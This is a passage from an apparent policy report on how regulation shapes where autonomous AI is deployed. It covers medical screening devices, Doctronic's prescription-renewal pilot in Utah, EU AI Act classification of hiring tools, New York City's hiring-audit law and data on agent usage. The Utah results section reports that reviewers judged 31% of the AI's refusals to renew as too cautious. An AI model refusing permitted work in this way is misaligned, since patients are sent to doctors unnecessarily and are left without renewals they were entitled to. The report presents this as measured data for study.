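Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease it screens for and 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 had the disease, it would catch about 87 cases, miss 13 and refer 84 other patients unnecessarily. The FDA authorised the system through De Novo review in April 2018.

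IDx had a commercial reason to accept the burden. A clinic with no eye specialist gains little from software that needs one to check every answer, so the autonomous version was the valuable product. Approval also helped bring in money. A billing code for automated retinal reading took effect in 2021, and Medicare set a national rate for it in 2022. This fits the general model in which a reward for approval can outweigh delay. But the reward came slowly. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 insurance claims under the code between January 2021 and June 2023.

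Later firms had an easier path. In 2020 the FDA cleared EyeArt, a rival system, through 510(k) because it was similar to IDx-DR. IDx-DR's maker had paid to establish the category, and EyeArt's maker could use the lighter route without making its product less autonomous.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. European law requires an independent certifier to examine devices of this risk class. ChestLink issues reports only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and passes the rest to radiologists. Hospitals first test it on old images, then supervise its reports before letting it run on its own.

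Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the system on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). It correctly held back 99.1% of the abnormal images for a radiologist. Its confidence was high enough for it to report on 28% of the normal images, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. Oxipit sought review for full autonomy after narrowing the task to the easiest cases. Safety is enough to explain that choice, since a system that missed more disease would have been hard to defend under any rules.

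These firms show that review does not always push makers towards assistive products, but not how often it does, because registers do not record autonomous versions that companies gave up on.

### Doctronic in Utah

Doctronic, which offers a free medical chatbot, found a way under state law for its AI to act autonomously. The company said it already had a network of doctors in all 50 states who saw patients by video for $39. It wanted its AI to renew prescriptions, which American law reserves for licensed professionals.

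Utah could waive that law because it runs a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator relaxes or supervises rules for a chosen trial. Doctronic approached the state, and in October 2025 the two signed a 12-month agreement that allowed one extension. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

A patient pays $4, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It can send a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy or pass the case to a doctor. The original list of about 190 eligible medicines excluded controlled substances but included blood thinners. The AI may not start a new prescription or change a dose.

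The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the 250- and 1,000-patient limits apply to each group of medicines, which would help explain why the first phase has lasted so long.

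In return for these controls, Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against the AI for practising without a licence, and exempted it from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The division also protected doctors from discipline if they serve only as the named prescriber and have no contact with the patient. In the later phases, that would allow the human in the loop to have little role beyond being named on the prescription. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue.

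### Results of the pilot

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company's figure of 97% also counts renewals that a second doctor accepted after the first had asked for more information. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. On these figures, about one request in eleven went to a doctor unnecessarily.

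Doctronic's own doctors supplied these judgments. State of Utah slides on the early data report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which makes perfect agreement an unreasonable standard. After about three months, the state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefit.

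Journalists later obtained data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the early results. The two figures probably count different things, since some patients may give up or fail an identity check before the AI reaches a recommendation. Doctors flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns in cases where both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

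Doctronic has reported no adverse events. Even if the company would have known about every one, 600 renewals without harm would still be compatible with a true rate of harm as high as one in 200. The results so far are also a weak test of autonomy, because a doctor was still approving every renewal in advance in August 2026.

In a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or a doctor's notes, although some medicines on the list need regular blood tests. The proposal has the AI ask patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient may not know or may answer wrongly. A reviewer who sees only what the AI gathered could approve the same mistake, so agreement rates could miss the problem.

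Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That is a better defense of the first phase than of the later ones, in which a prescription can reach the patient before a doctor sees it.

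### Why Doctronic chose Utah

Doctronic's choice of Utah is good evidence of steering. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox". The company's proposal also cites Utah's shortage of primary care doctors, but many states have such a shortage, and few could waive the prescribing rules. Other states it has mentioned as possible partners include Texas and Wyoming, which have similar schemes.

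Doctronic's choice of task has a more mixed explanation. The company argued in its proposal that routine refills are a lower-risk encounter and should therefore face "lower regulatory scrutiny". It also wrote that refills suited what its AI could already do and took up much of doctors' time. All of these can be true at once, and when easy tasks face light rules, it is often hard to tell how much the rules influenced the choice.

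It is doubtful that the pilot counts as arbitrage. Doctronic openly asked for an exemption and agreed to send monthly reports to the state's AI office, which ordinary telehealth companies do not have to do. Like the truck developers that could not operate in California, it was looking for a place where its product could be legal. The pilot is closer to regulatory entrepreneurship, because Utah designed the sandbox to inform future legislation. Bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states would license AI medical services, and many of these bills are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

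The stronger case for arbitrage concerns federal law. According to Perrone, Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But software that questions patients and renews their prescriptions does not fit the federal exemption for advice to professionals. Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for any permission it needs. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA. If the agency accepts their description, treating the software as medical practice rather than a device will have replaced premarket review with a state contract. Some experts think device law already covers Doctronic, but the FDA has so far indicated a hands-off approach.

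In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). They cover refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient.

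The state's AI office also published a draft law in November that would make a token reviewer much less useful. Nonalgorithmic explains that software would count as assistive only if a licensed professional evaluated each output for the particular patient before it took effect. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output proceed unless somebody objected would not be enough. A reviewer with too many cases or too little time would not count.

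The draft would allow software that acts before a meaningful review to operate only under a sandbox agreement, and whoever controlled the software would face malpractice claims as a health care provider. Doctronic's first phase might pass the test for meaningful review if the doctors have enough time and information, but its second and third phases would not.

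## Classification surveys and compliance counts: the EU AI Act and hiring tools

Utah's draft law would classify medical software by what its human reviewer actually does. The EU's AI Act gives much less weight to the reviewer and classifies software mainly by the use its maker intends. Makers of hiring software usually classify their own products under the Act, and no official checks the classification first. New York City likewise leaves employers to decide whether its law on hiring tools covers them, and researchers have counted how many employers published the audits it requires.

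### Risk tiers and the exemption for minor tasks

The AI Act bans a few practices, including most software that infers workers' emotions. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but these are subject to the Act's main requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and image generators are mostly subject to disclosure requirements, and most other software is subject to almost none. Developers of general-purpose models face separate rules.

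A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that already needs an outside examination under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, policing and employment, and the listed employment uses include recruitment.

Article 6(3) offers a way out. A provider (usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) may judge that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does one of four things:

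- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human judgment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk of harm is low. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability. Yew and colleagues note that several scholars, including Sandra Wachter, have criticised the provider's self-assessment as a weakness in the Act.

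### A tool that files CVs and a tool that ranks people

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications. One tool extracts each applicant's degree, past jobs and dates from the CV and files them in a database that recruiters can search. Another scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters the top five.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include close equivalents of both the filing tool and the ranking tool. The filing tool is exempt because it has no material effect on who gets the job. The ranking tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters may override it. It also evaluates people from their personal data, so it would probably count as profiling and lose the exemption anyway.

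The draft exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but treats as high-risk a tool that searches CVs by years of experience or technical skill and generates a shortlist. Products between these two are difficult to classify, because a recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years of Java" may get much the same list. The vendor has a fair claim to the exemption if the search returns 60 of 400 files in order of arrival, but a tool that sorts them by "best match" has begun to rank applicants.

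If a vendor leaves out the "best match" order to stay exempt, it is steering, but its product does less. Renaming the order "relevance" is attempted arbitrage, because it changes only the description.

The legal class also depends on who uses the tool. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the hiring category if only the jobseeker sees the results. An employment agency's software for matching people with vacancies is high-risk, even though the calculation may be nearly identical. The distinction is reasonable because a jobseeker can ignore a poor suggestion but cannot appeal to an employer that never saw the application.

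Under the draft, a provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The reviewer's role can help show that a task is merely preparatory, but it does not change the system's purpose. In one European Commission example, a background-check tool labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but employers may drop the "high risk" applicants before the caseworker reaches them, so the tool remains high-risk under the Act.

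The draft also limits what a vendor can gain by splitting a product into modules. If a filing module and a scoring module together influence a decision, authorities would assess them as a single system, as they would AI agents that work together. A vendor might instead forbid customers by contract from using its general-purpose assistant for hiring. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* concludes that such a clause will not protect the vendor unless the product and its other materials are consistent with it.

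These guidelines would leave less room for convenient classification, but they are not binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### Dates and registration after the Digital Omnibus

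The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images of children, and of identifiable adults without consent | 2 December 2026 |
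| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration* reproduces the clause that extends this duty to systems that providers have judged exempt under Article 6(3). Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a 2025 working document from the Council of the EU states that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so in practice hiring vendors seem to have nothing they must register before December 2027.

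When registration begins, an exempt system's entry will contain less than the original Act required. The European Commission's consolidated *Annex VIII* requires the provider to give the system's name, intended purpose and market status, and the Article 6(3) condition it relies on. Statewatch's *Annex II* contains the earlier list, which also included a short summary of the provider's reasons and the countries where it sold the system. Providers must still write a full assessment, but only authorities can demand to see it.

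Researchers will therefore be able to count the hiring tools whose providers claim they perform a "preparatory task", but not judge from the register whether those claims are plausible. Without the list of countries, they also cannot use it to test whether vendors of exempt tools favour particular national markets. Providers that make the boldest classification, deciding that their product has no listed use at all, do not have to register it, so the register will not include those products.

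The postponement also gives vendors a chance to steer by timing their launches. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same model to private employers for years without complying, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. If vendors respond to this incentive, launches should bunch in autumn 2027. Researchers would need to compare them with the same vendors' launches outside Europe, because companies often release products late in the year anyway.

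This advantage may not last long for software, because vendors constantly improve their products and a significant improvement would end the exemption. To keep the exemption, a vendor might hold back an update that made its rankings fairer or more accurate, which would leave applicants worse off than if the duties had applied to every product from the same day.

The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the product route into the high-risk class. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, and the Omnibus's preamble excludes functions that serve only convenience, automation or performance. This gives the maker's description more weight. But the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, so a robot maker could not exclude its collision detector by calling it a convenience.

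### Surveys of how many systems are high-risk

The most cited estimate of how the Act would classify real products comes from a March 2023 study by appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. The study examined 106 AI systems used in companies.

| Classification | Share | Approximate number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% | 19 |
| Low-risk | 42% | 45 |
| Unclear | 40% | 42 |

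The true high-risk share in this sample could therefore be between 18% and 58%. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. appliedAI chose the systems from business functions rather than drawing a random sample of the European market, so its figures can't be generalized to all AI systems.

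In April 2023 Marc Hauer and colleagues published a similar classification of AI products and projects listed by a German government-backed platform. With experts in computing and law, they judged that the Act would regulate about 30% of the systems and the rest would be low-risk. They too found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied, and they warned that their list was not representative.

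Both studies predate the final Act, including the present wording of Article 6(3), and the Commission's examples would now settle some of the unclear cases. Neither study shows how companies will classify their own products, because the researchers did the classifying. An ambiguous rule lets vendors choose the classification that suits them, but it would also lead honest vendors to different classifications.

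To detect self-serving classification, researchers would need to compare vendors' answers with independent ones for the same products. If independent experts split appliedAI's 42 unclear systems evenly between high-risk and low-risk, but the vendors called 40 of them low-risk, that would suggest a bias, though possibly an honest one, since vendors know more than outsiders about how customers use their products. A stronger sign of self-serving classification would be a vendor telling regulators that its tool only organised files while telling customers that it found the best candidates.

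In an earlier survey that appliedAI helped run, 113 AI start-ups in the EU answered questions about the planned law. About a third expected their systems to be high-risk, and 16% said they were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. Like other companies' threats to relocate, these answers are weak evidence of steering.

### Choosing among national sandboxes

The AI Act requires EU countries to provide regulatory sandboxes for AI systems that are not yet on sale. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently and that companies may respond with "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the country whose sandbox suits them best.

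The incentive to join an EU sandbox is weaker than in Utah, which agreed not to enforce some of its laws against Doctronic. Ahern points out that an EU sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules and that completing one does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. Some companies may stay away because they fear exposing trade secrets or find ordinary compliance simpler.

A sandbox also protects a company from administrative fines under the Act during the trial if it follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, and officials must give favourable weight to the report the company receives at the end. National regulators may differ in expertise and speed. Since a high-risk classification has the same effect throughout the EU, a lenient interpretation by one country's regulator could help a company sell in all 27 member states, though authorities elsewhere may still examine the product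 and reach a different conclusion.

Governments also have a motive to compete, because an early sandbox may attract AI businesses. Ahern cites financial technology research in which new sandboxes coincided with more venture investment, but notes that few empirical studies test whether sandboxes achieve their aims. Her analysis relied on public information about the 27 countries' preparations up to June 2025, when there was little sandbox use to observe, so sandbox arbitrage is still a prediction.

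Regulatory arbitrage between sandboxes, if it happens, will be hard to distinguish from ordinary convenience. A Portuguese company may choose a sandbox in Ireland because the staff there understand its technology or because its investors are in Dublin. The choice would be more suspicious if staff at Portugal's sandbox had already told the company that its product was high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus is meant to limit such differences. It lets the Commission set common rules on how sandboxes are run and governed, and lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox for systems it supervises directly, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

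### Products withheld from the EU

Large AI companies have repeatedly launched products later in the EU than in the United States. Most of the well-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act, though the Act's critics often cite these delays.

| Product | Delay or restriction | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection authority | Privacy |
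| Google's Bard chatbot | EU launch postponed from June to July 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Privacy |
| Meta AI | European launch paused in June 2024, then made in March 2025 with fewer features | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Withheld in June 2024, then released on EU iPhones in spring 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences since September 2024 exclude companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute concerned privacy |
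| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in December 2024, but not in the EU until February 2025 | OpenAI did not name a law |

Meta's dispute with regulators was over training AI on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the delay of its AI features on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, saying that compliance could weaken its users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that the delay amounted to an admission that the features would disable competition. Neither account is impartial, because both were parties to a wider dispute over the law.

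The timing is also evidence against the AI Act as the cause of the delays. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, after every delay in the table had begun. A company may prepare for a law before it applies, but has little reason to withhold a finished product that it could sell for another year.

OpenAI initially withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU. Neither country is bound by the AI Act, but both have privacy laws similar to the EU's, so privacy law is a better explanation for the delay than the AI Act. A shortage of computing capacity might also explain part of it.

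In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta disputed how to comply with the Act, but it stayed in the European market and remained subject to the law.

These cases are good evidence that European law influences where companies launch products, but weak evidence that companies are avoiding the AI Act's high-risk category, since chatbots and video generators are not high-risk merely because they are powerful. Better evidence of avoidance would be a hiring vendor that sold a ranking tool in the United States but only a filing tool in Europe.

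### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is older than the EU's hiring rules and has produced more data. The city has enforced it since July 2023 against employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". They must obtain an independent audit for race and sex bias no more than a year before using the tool, post a summary of the audit online, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

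The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. In its rules, the city's consumer and worker protection department narrowed that phrase to mean relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

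Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%. The employer needs an audit because the score counts more than any other criterion. If the employer gives the score and the interview 40% each, it may not need an audit, even though the score's weight hasn't changed. An employer could also give a manager's impression 45% on paper while the manager always follows the score.

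This makes a nominal human reviewer far more useful to an employer in New York than to a vendor in the EU. In New York, the reviewer's decision can exempt the tool from the law, and applicants cannot see how much weight that decision received. A large employer that automatically rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants on the score alone would find it much harder to argue that the law does not apply.

### What the missing audits mean

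For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found posted audits at only 18 (4.6%) and the required notice to candidates at 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers might not use such software, or they might use it but have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it because humans retain discretion. They might also know that the law applies and have ignored it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law.

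The compliance rate depends almost entirely on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. If only 20 did, 18 audits would mean that 90% complied. If 235 did, the rate would be under 8%. A survey to find this number would need to cover both whether employers use hiring software and how much weight they give to the results.

The published audits compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8, which American employment lawyers often use as a rough warning line for discrimination. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or vendors may have corrected them before the audit, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them.

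Interviews with auditors support that last possibility. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues found that auditors, vendors and employers had to work out the law's scope among themselves because its definitions were unclear. Some auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private on their lawyers' advice. An employer that does this knows enough about its tool to have considered the law, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But it may have sincerely believed that the tool was outside the law and obtained the audit as a precaution.

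Employers also had reason not to publish audits. A violation costs up to $500 on the first day and between $500 and $1,500 on each later day, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,000. But the city rarely investigated, and a published audit showing a large gap between groups could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

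The gap between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city had missed possible breaches, though a company could still show that its tool was outside the law. The result cannot be extended to all New York employers. The small number of complaints is equally uninformative, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them. Auditors who called the city's helpline also found that operators often sent complaints about hiring tools to the wrong place.

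Local Law 144 therefore provides the best data on compliance but only moderate evidence of steering. The data show that employers can avoid disclosure without attracting much attention when a law's scope depends on human discretion, but not how many employers gave recruiters more influence because of the law, or how many would have kept a recruiter in charge anyway for fear of rejecting good applicants.

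### The SCHUFA ruling

European courts had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman who then failed to get a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely advised its clients, who made the decisions.

The answer mattered because the EU rule covers only "solely" automated decisions. If the bank alone made the decision, an employee's involvement could take that decision outside the rule, and SCHUFA would be outside it too because it had decided nothing. The woman would then have had no effective right to an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

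On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in people's protection and make the rule easy to circumvent. Such a decision needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards.

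The ruling implies that if an employer almost always rejects applicants with low scores, a hiring software vendor cannot rely on the employer's formal power to accept them. But the court did not define how strongly a client must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. An employer that rejects 95% of low-scoring applicants probably draws strongly on the score, while one that rejects 55% may not. Even a high rate is not conclusive, because a recruiter who read every application carefully might have rejected the same people.

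### "Controlling factor" and other wordings

American legislators have tried several phrases for how much influence software must have on a decision before a law applies. In March 2024 the news site The Record reported that Workday, which sells hiring software to large employers, was promoting bills in several states that would cover a tool only if it was a "controlling factor" in a decision. Critics objected that employers could nearly always say that a recruiter made the final decision.

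A narrow phrase is defensible because employers use software at many points in hiring, and a law that covered every spreadsheet would impose costs without protecting many applicants. Workday also had an interest in the narrower wording, which would give its customers fewer duties. Workday's lobbying, like Tesla's letters to the DMV, shows only that the company cared about the legal category.

Workday made a similar argument in court. Derek Mobley, who says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through the company's system, sued it for discrimination in 2023. Workday replied that its customers, not its software, made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50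 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The wording now varies widely:

| Law | Software it covers | Effect of a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Software intended for a listed use, unless exempt | Does not remove the tool from the high-risk class by itself |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Can take the tool outside the law if other factors count at least as much |
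| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Systems that make a decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Little, if the output helps with the decision and could alter it |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Technology used to "materially influence" a decision | Depends on how far the output affects the result |
| California's civil rights rules | Systems that make an employment decision or facilitate a human one | None on scope |
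| California's privacy rules | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Takes the tool outside the rules if the review meets three conditions |

Colorado's original law would have covered many more hiring tools than a "controlling factor" test would. It borrowed the EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Companies objected to its cost, and legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law is due to apply from January 2027. It would probably still cover a tool if a recruiter read its ranking and then interviewed the top five people, since the ranking determined who got an interview.

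California has separate civil rights and privacy rules for automated systems. The civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to these systems, so there is little reason for them to exclude tools that only assist human decisions. The privacy rules give people rights to information and sometimes to opt out, and businesses that already use such technology for important decisions must comply by January 2027. An earlier draft of the privacy rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped those words in 2025 after businesses objected.

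A reviewer takes a tool outside California's privacy rules only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every ranking unread would not qualify. An employer that trains its recruiters and gives them time to disagree has changed its hiring process to meet the rule, which may be what the agency wanted. Records of how long recruiters spend on each file and how often they depart from the ranking would help show which employers have done this, but the rules do not require companies to publish them.

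## Usage data and company surveys: where software agents are deployed

Employers rarely publish how closely recruiters check candidate rankings, but companies that supply AI models can log how often people approve or interrupt the software's actions. These logs roughly indicate whether autonomy is concentrated where rules are light. Most cover software agents, AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending emails or placing trades.

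### What the logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file. Anthropic's model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that worked independently scored higher on autonomy than those that followed explicit instructions.

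Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Finance, sales, customer service and online retail each made up no more than a few percent. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of calls, but the true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved.

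Counting tool calls also inflates software's share. Suppose one agent fixes 100 bugs with 50 calls each, and another handles 100 insurance claims with 5 calls each. Each agent does half of the tasks, but bug fixing makes up 91% of the calls. Some of the recorded actions may also have been tests, since Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its model ordered took place.

In a later study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

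In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and compared their downloads with usage studies from several AI companies.

| Data | Period | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| World workforce | 2023–2024 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot | January–September 2024 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
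| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | 36.6% | 7.9% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July–October 2025 | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | May–November 2025 | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude, when used through other companies' software | November 2025 | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| Public agent tools, by downloads | November 2024–February 2026 | 92.0% | 1.1% |

Computing is overrepresented in every dataset, but by how much depends heavily on who uses the service. Programmers are the main users of public tool libraries. Ordinary people use Comet to browse the web, and computing makes up less than a third of its use even though it works with very little supervision. The 92% is therefore a poor estimate of programming's share of all autonomous work.

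Health care, logistics, industry, public safety and a few other fields together accounted for about 1% of downloads in Stein's data. Tools for taking action, rather than reading or analysing information, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. A download does not prove that anyone used the tool, and the count excludes companies' private tools.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, based on public information and correspondence with their developers. Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of them, and Chinese companies make five. Developers advertise 12 of the agents for research, 11 for automating business tasks such as sales and personnel work, and seven for operating websites or other programs.

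The index leaves out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, so it is little help in comparing regulated fields with unregulated ones. It does show that autonomy can vary widely without any obvious difference in law. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly rate between 1 and 3, and browser agents rate 4 or 5. Business agents often reach 3 to 5 once a company has deployed them. A chat assistant and a browser agent from American companies face much the same rules, so product design better explains the difference in their autonomy.

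Developers disclose little about their agents' safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests they did not publish, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer limited an agent because it failed a test or because a lawyer advised caution.

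### Why programming came first

Programming is almost unregulated. Programmers need no licence, and most software goes on sale without premarket review. But programming also differs from medicine, law and finance in other ways that favour agents, so the lack of regulation may not be why agents spread there.

Code is easy to check, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic gives this as a reason why agents may spread more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort. Anthropic sells agents and advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, so it has an interest in explanations that do not depend on regulation. However, independent research is consistent with its explanation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had built agents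 for real users. Coding was a rare case in which tests gave fast feedback. A team whose agent prepared requests for health insurance approval learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

Pan and colleagues found only one team that let its agent explore freely instead of following a planned sequence. That agent maintained computer infrastructure, and it worked in an isolated test environment where software automatically checked its changes.

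Programmers can also undo most mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code. Developers can train models on huge amounts of public code, while medical records are mostly private. The people who build agents are programmers themselves, so they quickly notice faults in coding agents and have a personal reason to fix them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new packages of agent tools published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

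The table compares five fields. The entries for regulation, checking and errors are rough judgments. The last column gives Anthropic's average autonomy scores for particular groups of actions, not for whole fields.

| Field | Regulation | Ease of checking | Cost of an error | Observed autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Light | High | Low before release, higher afterwards | 8.0 for monitoring computer systems, 4.8 for installing fixes on live websites |
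| Office administration | Light | Fairly high | Usually low | 7.6 for sending meeting reminders |
| Cryptocurrency trading | Lighter than banking | Fairly high, since losses soon appear | High and hard to reverse | 7.7 |
| Health insurance approvals | Heavy | Low, since mistakes appear late | High | No score, but the agent follows a fixed sequence |
| Medicine | Heavy | Low, since it often takes an expert | High | 3.2 for retrieving patients' records |

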